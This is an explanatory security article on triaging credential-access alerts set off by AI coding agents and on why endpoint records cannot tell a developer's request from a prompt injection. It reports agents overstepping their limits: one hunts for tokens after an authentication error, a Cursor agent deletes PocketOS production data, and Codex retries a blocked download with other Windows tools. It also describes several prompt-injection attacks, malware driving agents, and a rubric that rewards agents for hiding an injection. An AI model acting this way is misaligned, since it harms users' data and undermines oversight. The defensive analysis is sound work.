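# Deciding whether a credential alert from an AI coding agent reflects a developer's request or an attack

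## The alert, the coding agent and the analyst's question

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software records process, file and network events on a computer and raises alerts on suspicious ones. Many of these alerts concern credential access, meaning the reading or decrypting of stored passwords, keys, tokens or browser cookies. Security teams take them seriously because an intruder with a working password seldom needs to break through any other defense.

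Coding agents now set off credential alerts too. A coding agent, such as Claude Code, Codex or Cursor, is a program in which a language model carries out software tasks by running commands and editing files on a developer's machine. Here, "developer" means the person whose account and machine the agent uses. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026), an analysis of records from customers' Windows machines, found that detection rules that used to catch little except attackers now also go off on harmless agent work. But an agent steered by an attacker can set off the same rules, so the analyst who opens the alert has to work out whose instruction the agent was following.

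### A constructed alert

The following case is constructed. It describes no real incident, and its details are deliberately ordinary.

A developer on a macOS laptop asks a coding agent to fix a failing deployment. Some minutes later the agent starts a shell, and the shell prints a stored deployment password from the keychain, the place where macOS keeps credentials. The EDR software raises a high-severity alert with this process tree:

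```
Terminal
└─ zsh                  (the developer's shell)
   └─ coding agent
      └─ zsh            (a shell the agent started)
         └─ security find-generic-password -g -s deploy-prod
```

In the last line, which is the important one, `security` is a program that comes with macOS, `find-generic-password` looks up an item in the keychain, `-g` displays the password, and `deploy-prod` is the item's name. The analyst calls the developer, who remembers asking about the deployment but does not remember mentioning a password.

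### What the EDR software recorded

EDR products for the Mac can get their events from Endpoint Security, a macOS programming interface. Daniel Roethlisberger, an Apple security engineer, described it to developers as a stream of security events for antivirus, EDR and data-leak prevention products. Apple lets these products either allow or block an event before it happens, or be notified afterwards. In the constructed case the product was only notified, so the command had finished before anyone saw the alert.

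For each program start, Apple's *es_event_exec_t* lists the program's arguments, environment variables and file descriptors, the numbered channels through which it reads and writes. *es_process_t* adds the executable file, the start time, the terminal, the code signature, the user and the parent process. The analyst can establish from these fields that `security` ran at a known time, under the developer's account, with arguments requesting the item `deploy-prod`.

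Apple's *Event Types* covers file opens and writes, program starts and exits, signals, sockets and much else, but it has no type for reading a keychain item, for text that a program prints, or for a message that someone types to a language model. The analyst therefore has to infer that the command printed the password, which is fairly safe if the program exited without an error. The developer's request is missing altogether. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a monitoring system at Uber, describes the same gap when an agent writes a file. EDR software captures the write, but not the prompt that led to it or the model's reasoning about what to write.

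The analyst does have the process tree, the record of which program started which. Analysts usually read it from the bottom up, starting with the program that triggered the alert and following each process to its parent until they reach one they recognize. Here `security` leads to a shell, the shell to the agent, and the agent to the developer's own terminal window. This is useful because malware that the developer had opened by mistake, say from a downloaded disk image, would normally be on a different branch with no coding agent above it.

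An analyst needs to know where a process tree has gaps. If a parent exits while its child is still running, macOS assigns the child a new parent, but the original parent's ID remains in a separate field. A shell sometimes replaces itself with the program it launches, so a level seems to be missing. Some agent activity adds nothing to the tree. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) points out that an agent starts no shell when its tools run inside its own process, for instance to edit files or make web requests.

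The account name does not distinguish the developer from the agent either, because both appear in the record as the same user. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent can use any command the developer could run from the terminal.

### What the rule matched

A detection rule is a set of conditions on recorded events. Rules for the keychain usually start from MITRE's *Credentials from Password Stores* (2020), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques. It advises defenders to look for use of the `security` program, or direct access to the keychain's files, combined with an abnormal parent process or an unexpected user.

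Published rules apply that advice by matching text. *Suspicious Keychain Access Via Security Utility* (Chris S, 2025) provides an experimental rule with three conditions. The program must be `security`; its command line must contain one of a few operations, such as dumping the keychain or finding a password; and it must also contain a flag that decrypts or displays the secret. The rule excludes commands whose parent process is Apple's Keychain Access or settings application. The constructed command meets all three conditions, and its parent is a shell, so the alert fires.

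Other rules would not have fired. Elastic's *Keychain Password Retrieval via Command Line* also monitors `security`, but it requires the name of a browser, such as Chrome or Safari, in the command because it is meant to detect browser password theft. Elastic's newer rule for AI tools, *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files*, fires when a process named `claude`, `codex`, `cursor` or the like opens a credential file. In the constructed case, the process that requested the password is named `security`, so that rule does not match it. The same read could produce a high-severity alert at one company and nothing at another, so the presence of an alert is only weak evidence of how unusual the agent's behaviour was.

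MITRE's "abnormal parent" condition is the hard one to apply here. A shell under a coding agent was an unusual parent for a keychain lookup a few years ago, but it may now be the most common one on a laptop where the developer uses an agent all day.

### How the agent came to run the command

A coding agent works in a loop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets it out for OpenAI's Codex, and the loop in Claude Code is similar in outline. In the constructed case it would run like this:

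1. The developer types a message asking for the deployment to work again. The agent software adds it to a list that already contains standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and facts such as the current folder.
2. The software sends the whole list to the model, usually on a provider's servers.
3. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request that the agent software perform one action, such as running a shell command.
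4. The software runs the command. At this step the process tree grows.
5. The software appends the command's output to the list and sends the longer list back to the model. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the model returns a message for the developer instead of another tool call.

One request can set off a long chain of these steps. Bolin mentions that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, the period between a developer's message and the agent's reply. The developer may not see every command. Anthropic now starts most interactive sessions in a mode where a classifier, a program that sorts actions by risk, blocks the risky ones and lets the others run without asking. A developer who remembers only the deployment may therefore be accurately describing what appeared on the screen.

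The agent may have looked up the password for an innocent reason. Suppose it runs the deployment and gets an authentication error. It opens the deployment script, finds that the script takes its password from the keychain, and repeats the lookup to see whether the stored value is still there. The agent would then have looked up the password because of what it read, even though nobody mentioned one.

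An attack can work the same way, because everything the agent reads goes into the context window along with the developer's request. The context window is the text the model uses to produce its next output. In Claude Code it holds the conversation, file contents, command output and standing instructions together. Codex keeps these items in a list and labels them. Some have a role, and the roles have an order of priority, while command output has its own type. (Confusingly, Codex gives the role "developer" to instructions from the agent software and its settings, and the role "user" to what the person types and to some text the person did not type, such as the name of the current folder.) The labels indicate how much weight the model should give an item, but a sentence in a log file or on a web page can still influence the next tool call.

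In prompt injection, someone abuses this arrangement by placing instructions in material the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from the developer. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this indirect prompt injection because the instructions arrive through a less trusted source and not from the user. In its example, a user asks an agent to download a software release and upload it to a code repository. An instruction planted on the release page causes the agent to register an attacker's access key as well. Legitimate and malicious tool calls alternate in the same log. The agent still carries out the upload, so a developer who checked only whether the job got done would find nothing wrong.

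In the constructed alert, an instruction planted in something the agent read while investigating the error could therefore have led to the same keychain command. This is one of several explanations that fit the record.

### Three questions for the analyst

Triage is the first decision on an alert, whether to close it, investigate further or respond. The verdict is the analyst's recorded conclusion about what caused the alert, and it may come much later. An analyst can easily get both wrong by treating "is this alert real?" as one question instead of three.

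The first and easiest question to settle is whether the alert is accurate. The rule describes a program that displays a keychain password from the command line, and the process record shows such a program. The alert is therefore accurate unless the lookup failed.

Whether anyone authorised the action is a separate matter. In a Windows case reported by Sophos, a browser-automation add-on for Claude Code started a PowerShell command to decrypt browser data. Sophos judged that the work was almost certainly benign and that the rule was right to fire. In one of its products, Microsoft calls this combination a "benign true positive", meaning activity that is suspicious but not malicious, such as an authorised penetration test. It reserves "false positive" for activity that is confirmed to be harmless. In another product, Microsoft has a class for expected activity, which includes unusual behaviour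 from trusted applications and users. It separates this class from false positives because alerts about expected activity can still help to catch real threats, whereas a false positive is an alert the team does not want to see again. An analyst who files the keychain read as a false positive because the developer turned out to have wanted it is in effect recommending that the team weaken a rule that worked.

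Authorisation is hard to establish, even when the developer cooperates, because requests to agents name a goal and leave out the steps. Yao and colleagues treat this as a basic difficulty in tracing attacks, since legitimate work often needs operations that the user never specified. A request to repair a deployment makes it plausible that the agent would need the deployment password, but it does not amount to permission to print it.

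The analyst must still decide whether there is harm to contain. Containment means limiting damage before the cause is known, for example by replacing a credential or isolating a machine. The software sends a command's output back to the model, so unless the model runs on the laptop itself, the password probably went to the model provider. Claude Code also saves each tool result in a plain-text file in the developer's home folder. Both happen even when the alert comes from a developer's request. Whether they amount to harm depends on the company's agreement with the provider and on who else can read that folder, but a company may well want a new password even after the developer has confirmed everything. Conversely, an injected instruction can make the agent read a password that never reaches the attacker.

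The analyst has to work through all this quickly. Elastic's keychain rule runs every five minutes, so an agent can take many more steps before an alert exists. The alert is marked high severity and joins a queue of mostly harmless alerts. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) studied this problem from the analysts' perspective in *99% False Positives*.

Published guidance differs on the first step. Elastic's guide for the keychain rule, which the company says it produced with generative AI and then reviewed, lists isolating the machine from the network first. The guide for the AI-tool rule starts with reviewing the process that opened the file and goes on to replacing any credential the tool may have exposed. For a single deployment password, reviewing and replacing looks like the better default. Isolating the laptop stops the developer's work and doesn't protect a password that has already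 left it. Replacing the password takes perhaps an hour, though it will break a deployment if someone misses a place where the old value was in use.

The practical order is to confirm from the process record that the read took place, find out what the password opens and where the output may have gone, and replace the password if the findings are worrying. Whether the developer authorised the read can be settled later. That question usually takes longest to answer because it depends on the developer's memory and the agent's saved log of the session, and a possibly stolen password keeps working if the analyst insists on answering it first.

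## Six explanations for the same credential alert

A new password limits the damage from a credential read, but the analyst still has to find out what caused it. At least six chains of events can put such a read underneath a coding agent:

1. The agent software read its own login token, which it needs to contact the model provider.
2. The developer asked the agent to use the credential.
3. The agent chose to read the credential while working on a legitimate task, although nobody had mentioned it.
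4. A prompt injection led the model to issue the command.
5. Code from a repository, a hook or a package ran beneath the agent without the model choosing it. (A hook is a command that the agent software runs automatically at a set point, such as the start of a session.)
6. An intruder, or malware working for one, operated the agent.

The follow-up work depends on which explanation is correct. After an injection, someone has to find the planted text and check which other agents have read it. After an intrusion, someone has to clean up the whole machine. If the agent improvised, there was no attacker, and the sensible response is to limit what the agent can access.

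The process tree is fairly good at revealing an unexpected program above or below the agent, so it can often identify the agent's own token read or code from a repository, and sometimes an intruder. The tree usually looks the same whether the developer asked, the agent improvised, or planted text steered the agent, because in all three cases the model issues the command as a tool call.

### The agent's own login token

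While reviewing alerts from a Mac in July 2026, analysts at Elastic saw `security` printing a keychain item called `Claude Code-credentials`. The item is the token Claude Code uses to log in to Anthropic, and Elastic describes the read as documented, expected behaviour. This alert has the same program, the same operation and a flag that displays the secret, so it looks almost exactly like the constructed alert and differs mainly in the name of the item.

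Knowing which file was read is useful on Windows too. Elastic's rule for AI tools doesn't alert when Claude opens a file called `Local State` in its own application folder. Browsers such as Chrome have a file of the same name, and the rule would still raise an alert if Claude opened that one.

However, the item's name alone doesn't make a keychain read safe. Silverfort's *Skipping the lock* showed that any process running under the developer's account can read Claude Code's token without a password prompt. Claude Code creates the keychain item by calling `security`, and by default macOS lets the program that created an item read it again without asking. Anything on the machine can run `security`. Claude Desktop instead ties its keychain item to its own code signature, so macOS asks for the login password when another program tries to read it.

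Silverfort confirmed the weakness in version 2.1.185 and reported it on June 25, 2026. Anthropic closed the report 19 minutes later, saying that it fully trusts processes running as the same user. In July it added that it was tracking a tighter access control as a hardening measure. Anthropic has a point, since malware with access to the developer's account can do plenty of other damage. But the item is a valuable target because it contains a long-lived refresh token, which a thief can exchange for new access tokens until someone revokes it. It may also hold tokens for servers connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data.

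Silverfort advises defenders to check the process ancestry of credential reads. Legitimate reads trace back to the Claude program, while suspicious ones come from a standalone shell command, an editor extension or a package's install script. This catches ordinary malware, but commands issued by the model also trace back to the Claude program, so an agent steered into printing its own token would pass the test.

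The analyst can narrow that gap by checking whether a tool call lies behind the read. *Mind the Gap* (Holmwood, 2026) recorded Claude Code on a clean Windows machine and compared the processes it started with the tool calls in its network traffic and telemetry. In one run, 26 processes matched no tool call. They included Git commands, registry queries and a search for other editors, all started by the agent software itself. Some of this housekeeping also sets off alerts. *FP*, a post on the security company Rapid7's forum, reports that Claude Code's search for Python reliably triggers a high-priority rule for disguised PowerShell commands.

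Holmwood did not test the Mac's keychain, but a routine token read from it should likewise happen without a tool call. The session record is the agent's saved log of messages, tool calls and tool results. If it contains a tool call to read the token, the analyst should stop treating the read as routine.

### Code beneath the agent

If a read traces back to the agent but matches no tool call and has nothing to do with the agent's own login, the analyst should suspect code from the project.

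Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) demonstrated two ways for this to happen. In Codex, a project's settings can name a local MCP server, a program that Codex starts on the developer's machine when the developer opens the trusted project. In Claude Code, a project's settings could change where the computer looks for programs, so when Claude Code automatically ran Git at startup, it ran a substitute from the repository. In both cases, the developer had only agreed to trust the folder, and the attack needed neither a reply from the model nor approval of a shell command.

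Anthropic's *Environment variables* explains that settings of this kind, when checked into a project, apply to everyone working on it. According to *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic received three reports between mid-2025 and January 2026 that earlier versions of Claude Code ran code even before the developer had consented to anything. Anthropic fixed the problem by making Claude Code wait for the developer to accept the trust prompt before reading the project's settings.

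Criminals use the same approach. Datadog Security Labs cites a campaign in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to copy and trust malicious projects. The editor Visual Studio Code then ran a task from the project. Datadog also cites three malicious packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, that installed Claude Code hooks, which ran whenever the developer reopened an affected project.

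Timing is probably the most useful trace. If the read happened after the agent started but before the developer's first message, the model cannot have chosen it in response to a request in that session. The full path of each program also matters, because a `git` or `python3` inside the project folder is more worrying than one in a system folder. Datadog recommends combining ancestry, path, working folder, environment and timing, since normal Git and MCP activity makes each one noisy on its own.

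The process tree often has a script or interpreter from the project between the agent and the credential read. But a hook that consists of one command can produce the same chain of agent, shell and `security` as in the constructed alert.

According to *Environment variables*, an unofficial copy of Anthropic's reference, Claude Code sets `CLAUDECODE` to 1 in the shells it opens for the model's commands but not in hooks. If the EDR product records environment variables, an analyst can check for this one. A hook is more likely if it is missing. Its presence is weaker evidence because programs inherit the variable from their parents, so a package's install script also has it if the model ran the installation. Malicious code could also set it.

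Ancestry can also mislead analysts, because an agent above a credential read may not be the one the read should be attributed to. Canale and Soulis had a coding agent run the experiments for their detector. The detector assigned each MCP server to the nearest program above it that was connected to a language model, so in the first run it attributed a server from one of the experiments to the coding agent. That agent was the server's ancestor, but it was running the experiment, not being tested.

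### An intruder operating the agent

Sometimes the suspicious program is the one that launched the agent. In *Commanding attention*, an article for the security company Red Canary, Griggs reports that attackers who compromised npm packages in 2025 used AI command-line tools already on their victims' machines. In the compromise known as s1ngularity, the attacker prompted the tool to search the disk for files that might hold cryptocurrency wallets, keys or other secrets, and to list their locations. The malware needed very little search code because the agent did the searching.

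Griggs then tested what such activity looks like in EDR records. Claude Code, running on Linux, created a file with its built-in tools, then through a local MCP server, and then through an MCP server on another machine. The first two tests left ordinary process starts and file events. In the third, the machine running Claude Code recorded only an outgoing network connection, under the process that had launched the agent. Griggs concluded that nothing about these tools stands out in the telemetry.

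How the agent started is better evidence. A developer normally launches it from a terminal or an editor, whereas malware in a package may launch it from an install script, in which case the process tree would show a package manager and a script above the agent. Malware also has to supply a prompt, and if it does so on the command line, the EDR record may contain the attacker's full instruction. The analyst wouldn't get that much evidence under any of the other explanations. Still, developers also run agents from scripts and scheduled jobs, so an agent with no terminal above it isn't proof of an intruder.

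Prompt logs can provide a second check. Claude Code stores prompts in `.claude/history.jsonl` in the developer's home folder, and Google's Gemini CLI has a similar log. A prompt that the developer did not write makes an intruder more likely.

If an intruder has taken over the developer's own session, for instance with remote-control software, and types into an agent that is already open, the process tree looks normal from the terminal down. The analyst then needs login and remote-access records, or confirmation from the developer that they were away at the time. An intruder who has stolen the agent's login token may not need the laptop again, so Silverfort recommends an alert whenever the same token appears on two machines.

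### Requested, improvised or injected

In the constructed alert, the item is `deploy-prod`, so the agent was not reading its own token. Nothing unexpected appears between the terminal and the agent, which counts against malware having launched the agent. If the agent is Claude Code and the `CLAUDECODE` variable is present, a hook is unlikely to have issued the command. The model therefore probably issued it, and the analyst has to work out why.

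A clear request would be a message such as "check whether the deployment password in the keychain still works". Evidence of a request is a message, sent before the agent read the credential, that asks for the credential or for something the agent cannot do without it. Published cases seldom include the developer's words, and Sophos had to judge even its browser-automation case from context.

Without such a message, the agent may have improvised. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident from the company's internal log in which an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and, without asking, searched environment variables and configuration files for other tokens it could use. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour, meaning the agent pursues the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve. It distinguishes this from an honest mistake,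 where the agent misjudges what an action will affect, such as by mistaking a shared resource for a test one. For triage, both count as the agent's own choice.

An agent that improvises can do as much harm as an attacker. In April 2026, a Cursor agent deleted production data belonging to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting provider, and looked for a token that would allow this. A press report in the AI Incident Database identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.6.

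The agent found the token in a file unrelated to its task. According to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, Crane's company had created the token only to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes. The deletion took nine seconds, and the latest available backup was three months old. An EDR rule with a list of well-known credential files might well have missed the read, because the token was in an ordinary project file.

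In both cases, the agent went looking for a credential shortly after an authentication failure. That sequence makes improvisation more likely, though an attack can also produce it. An analyst can sometimes see part of the sequence in the process record as a failed command followed by a search.

In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) built an attack around this kind of routine failure. They work for 0DIN, which SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo New Claude Code Attack Using Harmless-Looking Repositories* identifies as a Mozilla team. Their repository contained no malicious code, only normal-looking setup notes and a package that would not run until it was initialised. The developer asked Claude Code to get the project working. Claude Code installed the package, hit the error and ran the command recommended in the error message. That command started a setup script,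 which fetched a value from an attacker-controlled DNS record and ran it as a command. This gave the attacker a shell on the machine with all the developer's access.

This demonstration is close to the boundary between injected text and code beneath the agent. It began as an injection, because the planted error message led the model to run the setup command. But the command that opened the attacker's shell never appeared in the model's context. If the attacker used that shell to read a keychain item, the setup script and the shell would normally appear above `security` in the process tree, and the session record would contain a tool call for the setup but none for the keychain read. An analyst who finds no tool call for a credential read should therefore move up the tree to the nearest command that has one and check where the model got that command.

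Other injections make the model issue the harmful command itself, so the tree has no extra levels. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) describes tests on versions of Cursor and GitHub Copilot that are now old. The researchers hid instructions in a rule file, which gives a coding assistant standing guidance for a project, then set an ordinary programming task and recorded the commands the assistant ran. Their 314 attacks covered 70 techniques from MITRE's catalogue. Assistants that followed the hidden instructions could search project folders for sensitive files, and they worked around errors until they achieved the attacker's goal. A failed command followed by a search for credentials therefore does not rule out injection.

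The agent's own explanation isn't much better evidence. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which people attacked AI agents. The scoring rubric for one attack gave top marks when the assistant concealed the injection and presented the command as its own helpful step. Another criterion was whether the assistant had justified a destructive command as routine maintenance. The rubric shows what the attackers were aiming for, not how often they succeeded, but it is reason enough not to close an alert because the agent gave a sensible explanation.

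The evidence for injection is stronger if, before acting, the agent read outside text that names the credential, the command or a destination. A later step that the task didn't require also suggests injection, especially if it sends the secret elsewhere. The destination may look harmless. Anthropic describes a case in which hidden instructions in a file led its Cowork agent to upload a user's files to Anthropic's own service, which the network rules allowed. The instructions supplied the attacker's access key, so the files ended up in the attacker's account.

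Anthropic warns that after such an attack the log shows only a successful, authorised call, with no signal left to find. This is right about the log of the service that received the data, but it seems too pessimistic for a coding agent that saves its tool results, because those results may still include the planted text.

An attacker can also write the request that a developer gives the agent. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it. The prompt looked like routine instructions, but it included a step for Claude to read the machine's Amazon cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 attempts. The session record would show the employee giving the instruction, and the employee would truthfully confirm it. The analyst should still record this as an attack, so when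 a developer confirms a request, the analyst should ask whether they wrote it or pasted it.

For some alerts, none of this evidence is available. In one case Elastic reviewed, endpoint controls blocked a Cursor agent that tried to dump decrypted keychain contents and filter them for the login tokens of MCP servers and Linear, a project-tracking service. A developer might have asked the agent to repair a broken connection, the agent might have looked for a token on its own, or planted text might have prompted the attempt. For ambiguous cases in general, Elastic advises recording both readings when the evidence supports both.

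### Where to find the evidence

Some security products now attach part of the evidence to the alert. Microsoft says that when Defender blocks malicious activity by Claude Code or GitHub Copilot CLI, the analyst receives the agent and session context. An analyst handling an alert from an ordinary credential rule will usually have to collect that context from several places.

| Explanation | Evidence that favours it | Where to find it |
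|---|---|---|
| The agent software read its own login token | The item or file belongs to the agent, the agent software started the read, and no tool call asked for it | EDR process and file events; session record; login records, to check for use of the token on another machine |
| The developer asked for it | An earlier message asks for the credential or for work that requires it, and the developer wrote that message | Session record; prompt history; email and chat, in case the developer pasted the text |
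| The agent chose the step | No message asks for the credential, a step failed just before the read, and nothing the agent had read suggested the command | Session record; EDR process events; logs of the failed task |
| Planted text steered the agent | Outside text names the credential, command or destination, or a later step does not serve the task | Tool results in the session record; the original file or web page, if it has not changed; network logs |
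| Code ran beneath the agent | A project script sits between the agent and the read, the read came before the first message, or the `CLAUDECODE` variable is missing | EDR process events with full paths and environment; project settings, hooks and packages |
| An intruder operated the agent | An install script or other unexpected program launched the agent, or the developer does not recognise the prompt | EDR process events above the agent; prompt history; login and remote-access records |

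## Why process records do not show who gave the instruction

When the model issued the command, a closer reading of the process record or a better detection rule usually won't separate a developer's request from an injection. This limitation comes from where EDR software sits in the system, so a better product of the same kind would have it too.

### The argument

The argument has four premises:

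1. EDR software observes programs at their boundary with the operating system, where they start processes, open files and make network connections.
2. A developer's request and a planted instruction can lead the model to produce the same tool call.
3. The agent software runs a given tool call in the same way, whatever led the model to produce it.
4. The text that led to the call is somewhere in the context window, and no event at the operating-system boundary marks which part of that text the model acted on.

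If all four hold, the recorded event is only very weak evidence for one explanation over the other. The usual measure of this is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under the other. A ratio of 1 gives the analyst no reason to change their estimate, while a ratio of 10 is a strong hint that the first explanation is correct.

Here, one explanation is that the developer asked for this particular read, and the other is that planted text asked for it. Once the command is fixed, its source makes no further difference to what the operating system receives. So if the EDR record contains the full command line, the ratio for the event is simply the ratio for the command:

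```
P(event | request)         P(command | request)
--------------------   =   ----------------------
P(event | injection)       P(command | injection)
```

In the constructed alert, the command looked up one keychain item, `deploy-prod`. A developer's request to check the password would produce that command, and so would an attacker's planted text telling the agent to find the deployment password. The likelihood ratio between the two explanations should therefore be close to 1. This estimate is based on reasoning, and measuring the ratio would require a large collection of alerts with known causes.

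Suppose, for illustration, that one in 200 credential reads of this kind comes from a prompt injection. After the analyst has studied the process event, the chance of an injection is still about one in 200. An analyst who closes the alert because the process tree looks normal is relying only on injections being rare, which may be reasonable.

Some commands do change the odds of an attack. An attacker who has never seen the laptop doesn't know what its keychain items are called, so they have a reason to dump them all. If a full dump were ten times as likely under injection as under a developer's request, the odds of an attack in the invented example would rise from 1:199 to 10:199, or about 5%. That is high enough to deserve a quick response, but an attack would still be unlikely.

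An EDR record can include a prompt given on the command line, and some products attach session context to an alert. But a harmless prompt doesn't rule out a prompt injection, because the planted text arrives later, in something the agent reads.

The argument covers only commands that the model issued. For hooks and install scripts, the process record remains useful.

### A week of Windows alerts

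If requests and attacks can produce the same events, ordinary agent work should also trigger rules written to catch attackers. Sophos looked for this in a week of Windows records from June 2026. It counted unique machines where a process below an AI agent in the process tree triggered a blocking rule, which stops an action as well as reporting it. It counted machines rather than alerts so that one agent retrying the same command would not inflate the count.

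Credential access made up 56.2% of these hits, and execution, MITRE's category for running an attacker's code, made up 28.8%. The third-largest category, at 4.1%, was Sophos' own and covered machines where an extra layer of protection had activated. Every case Sophos examined in that category involved a program with a low reputation score, and none of the programs appeared malicious.

The mix of categories depends heavily on which rules Sophos sets to block. Among its silent rules, which record an action without stopping it, evasion was the largest category at 38.5%, followed by command and control (contact with an attacker's server) at 34.0%. Credential access was below 10%.

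Sophos published percentages without machine counts, a comparison group or a verdict on each alert. Its 56.2% figure doesn't measure the share of machines with agents where a credential alert occurred, or the share of credential alerts that agents caused.

The percentages may come from small counts. The shares for the three largest categories match 41, 21 and 3 machines out of 73, and those for the four credential rules match 20, 17, 6 and 4 out of 47. Larger totals could round to the same percentages, so this is only a guess at the scale. Sophos describes the data as a "first-pass, short signal dump". The data is good evidence that agents set off these rules, but it doesn't show how often such an alert turns out to be harmless.

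The credential rule that fired most often, with 42.6% of the credential hits, detects programs that decrypt browser credentials through the Data Protection API, a Windows service that encrypts secrets under a user's account. The browser-automation case, which Sophos judged almost certainly benign, triggered this rule. The add-on was GStack, a widely used pack of skills for AI agents, and its `/browse` skill connects the agent to a Chromium browser running in the background. The process tree ran from a bash shell through `browse.exe` and `node.exe` to PowerShell, which decrypted the data passed to it and returned the result. Presumably the automated browser needed the developer's existing logins.

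Sophos based its judgement on context, mostly the name of the tool. The name explains why such a program would decrypt browser data, but not who wanted the browser session. The developer may have typed `/browse`, the model may have picked the skill, or a web page the agent had read may have suggested it. The process tree below the agent would look the same in all three cases.

In another case, Claude closed a series of browser processes and then ran a Python script that opened the browser's credential stores. The same activity tree contained `cmdkey /list`, which lists the entries in Windows Credential Manager. Sophos calls this dumping stored credentials, although the command displays names and not passwords. Sophos wrote that this would be enough on its own to get an analyst on a call, but it left open whether the activity was malicious.

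The only other clue cited was the flag `--dangerously-skip-permissions` on Claude's command line. This permission bypass lets the agent run commands without asking the developer each time. It helps explain why nobody stopped the commands, but is weak evidence of who wanted them. A developer may use the flag to save time, and text planted by an attacker can then get the agent to run commands without the developer's approval.

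In a third case, Codex tried to download the ordinary Python installer from python.org. It called `certutil`, a Windows certificate program that can also fetch files and which attackers often use for downloads. Sophos' rule blocked the attempt at 06:47:35. Codex tried again one second later with a different output path. Ten minutes after that, it tried several more variations, and three seconds later it switched to `bitsadmin`, another Windows program that can fetch files. A different rule blocked that attempt.

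Sophos notes that switching tools after a block used to distinguish a live attacker from a simple script, but harmless agents now do it routinely. It is therefore no longer a useful sign that a person is at the keyboard. It also doesn't show whose instruction an agent is following, because agents that followed hidden instructions in the Cursor and Copilot tests worked around their errors too.

Sophos adds that Codex chose these tools "unprompted". This is probably right, because few developers would ask for `certutil` by name. But endpoint telemetry can't confirm it, and Sophos published neither the prompt nor a session record. Sophos was more cautious about Cursor's attempt to write a script into the Windows startup folder, which another rule blocked. The file's name suggested a link to a particular application, but Sophos said it could not confirm the script's purpose without seeing its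 contents.

### Behavioural twins

Canale and Soulis make a related argument formally in their November 2026 study of unapproved AI agents on company laptops. They describe a running program by two sets of observations, behaviour (β) and identity (ι). Behaviour covers the shape of the process tree, the pattern of commands, and the number and timing of network connections. Identity covers the names of the product, its publisher, and the service it connects to. Two programs *a* and *b* are behavioural twins when β(*a*) = β(*b*) but ι(*a*) ≠ ι(*b*).

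A detector that uses only β must give the same answer for both twins. If one is an AI agent and the other isn't, the detector either misses the agent or wrongly flags the other program. In the paper's example, the twins run the same script with the same shell and the same pattern of connections, but one connects to a language model and the other to an unrelated web service.

Canale and Soulis tested behavioural rules for detecting agents on one Windows workstation with 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components and 9 harmless workloads, repeating the set five times. One rule looked for an interpreter, such as Python, that had an encrypted web connection open and had started a shell, directly or through another process. A broader rule accepted any program with that pattern. Both rules flagged every harmless workload that resembled an agent. Their own detector, which also checks which service a program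 is connected to, flagged none of these workloads and found every agent in most runs.

The result for the twins follows almost by definition, since the researchers built them to match, and they call the formal statement trivial. They also note that real build tools are only near twins of agents. The experiment also shows that two plausible rules do fail in this way.

Canale and Soulis compare pairs of programs in which one uses AI, the other does not, and no attacker has steered either, so they do not test requests against injections. The remedy also depends on a difference in identity that a credential alert doesn't offer. Whether Claude Code reads a password because the developer asked or because of planted text, the same signed program contacts the same provider and starts the same shell. In the notation above, both β and ι match, so even a detector that used all of this information would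 have to treat the two reads alike. Canale and Soulis do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from their reasoning, and it leaves the analyst worse off than the problem they study does.

Finer measurements, such as the delay between the end of a model's response and the next command, might separate agents from other automation. In a credential case, that delay might help confirm that the model, rather than a hook, issued the command, but it would not show why the model did so.

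The study assumes that agents are inherently benign because their actions are the ones their users asked for. That simplification is fair when studying which tools employees have installed, but it should not be carried over to triage, where the analyst has to determine whether the user asked for the action that triggered the credential alert.

### A keychain read that Elastic attributed to attackers

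Investigators did decide in one incident that an AI application's credential read was hostile, which at first looks like a counterexample. *When trust becomes the payload*, a threat report by Terrance DeJesus that Elastic Security Labs published in late 2026, describes the incident. Commands run through the ChatGPT desktop application on a Mac read an internal infrastructure document and then extracted saved passwords from the user's keychain. According to DQ Channels, the report draws on confirmed intrusions and research from April to September 2026.

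Help Net Security's *An average of 8 minutes is all hackers need to log in* (2026) describes this as misuse by attackers who had already gained access, and adds that it does not establish a vulnerability in the application. Neither article reports that Elastic determined who prompted the command. An intruder may have typed a prompt into the application or had malware supply one. It is also unclear from the articles whether a prompt requested the passwords or the infrastructure document led the model to them.

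The same report's Windows case has better evidence, because a remote connection to the computer ties the agent's activity to an outsider. The intruder worked through Claude Code's add-on for Visual Studio Code, setting up tools and opening a hidden channel to a server elsewhere. The published accounts of the Mac case mention nothing comparable, though Elastic may well have had such evidence when it classed the case as an intrusion.

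Reading a document and then the keychain is not suspicious enough to establish that an agent was attacked. In the innocent version of the constructed alert, the agent reads the deployment script before the keychain, which is much the same order. An agent repairing infrastructure might also naturally read a document about it first. And if an attacker had edited the document, it could have contained the instruction. An analyst who knew only the order of events would have to choose between at least three explanations.

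Mike Nichols, who runs Elastic's security business, told Help Net Security that when an attacker is behind an agent, "its activity looks exactly like the employee who installed it". The commands themselves do look almost identical, but a remote login or a strange parent process can reveal an intruder.

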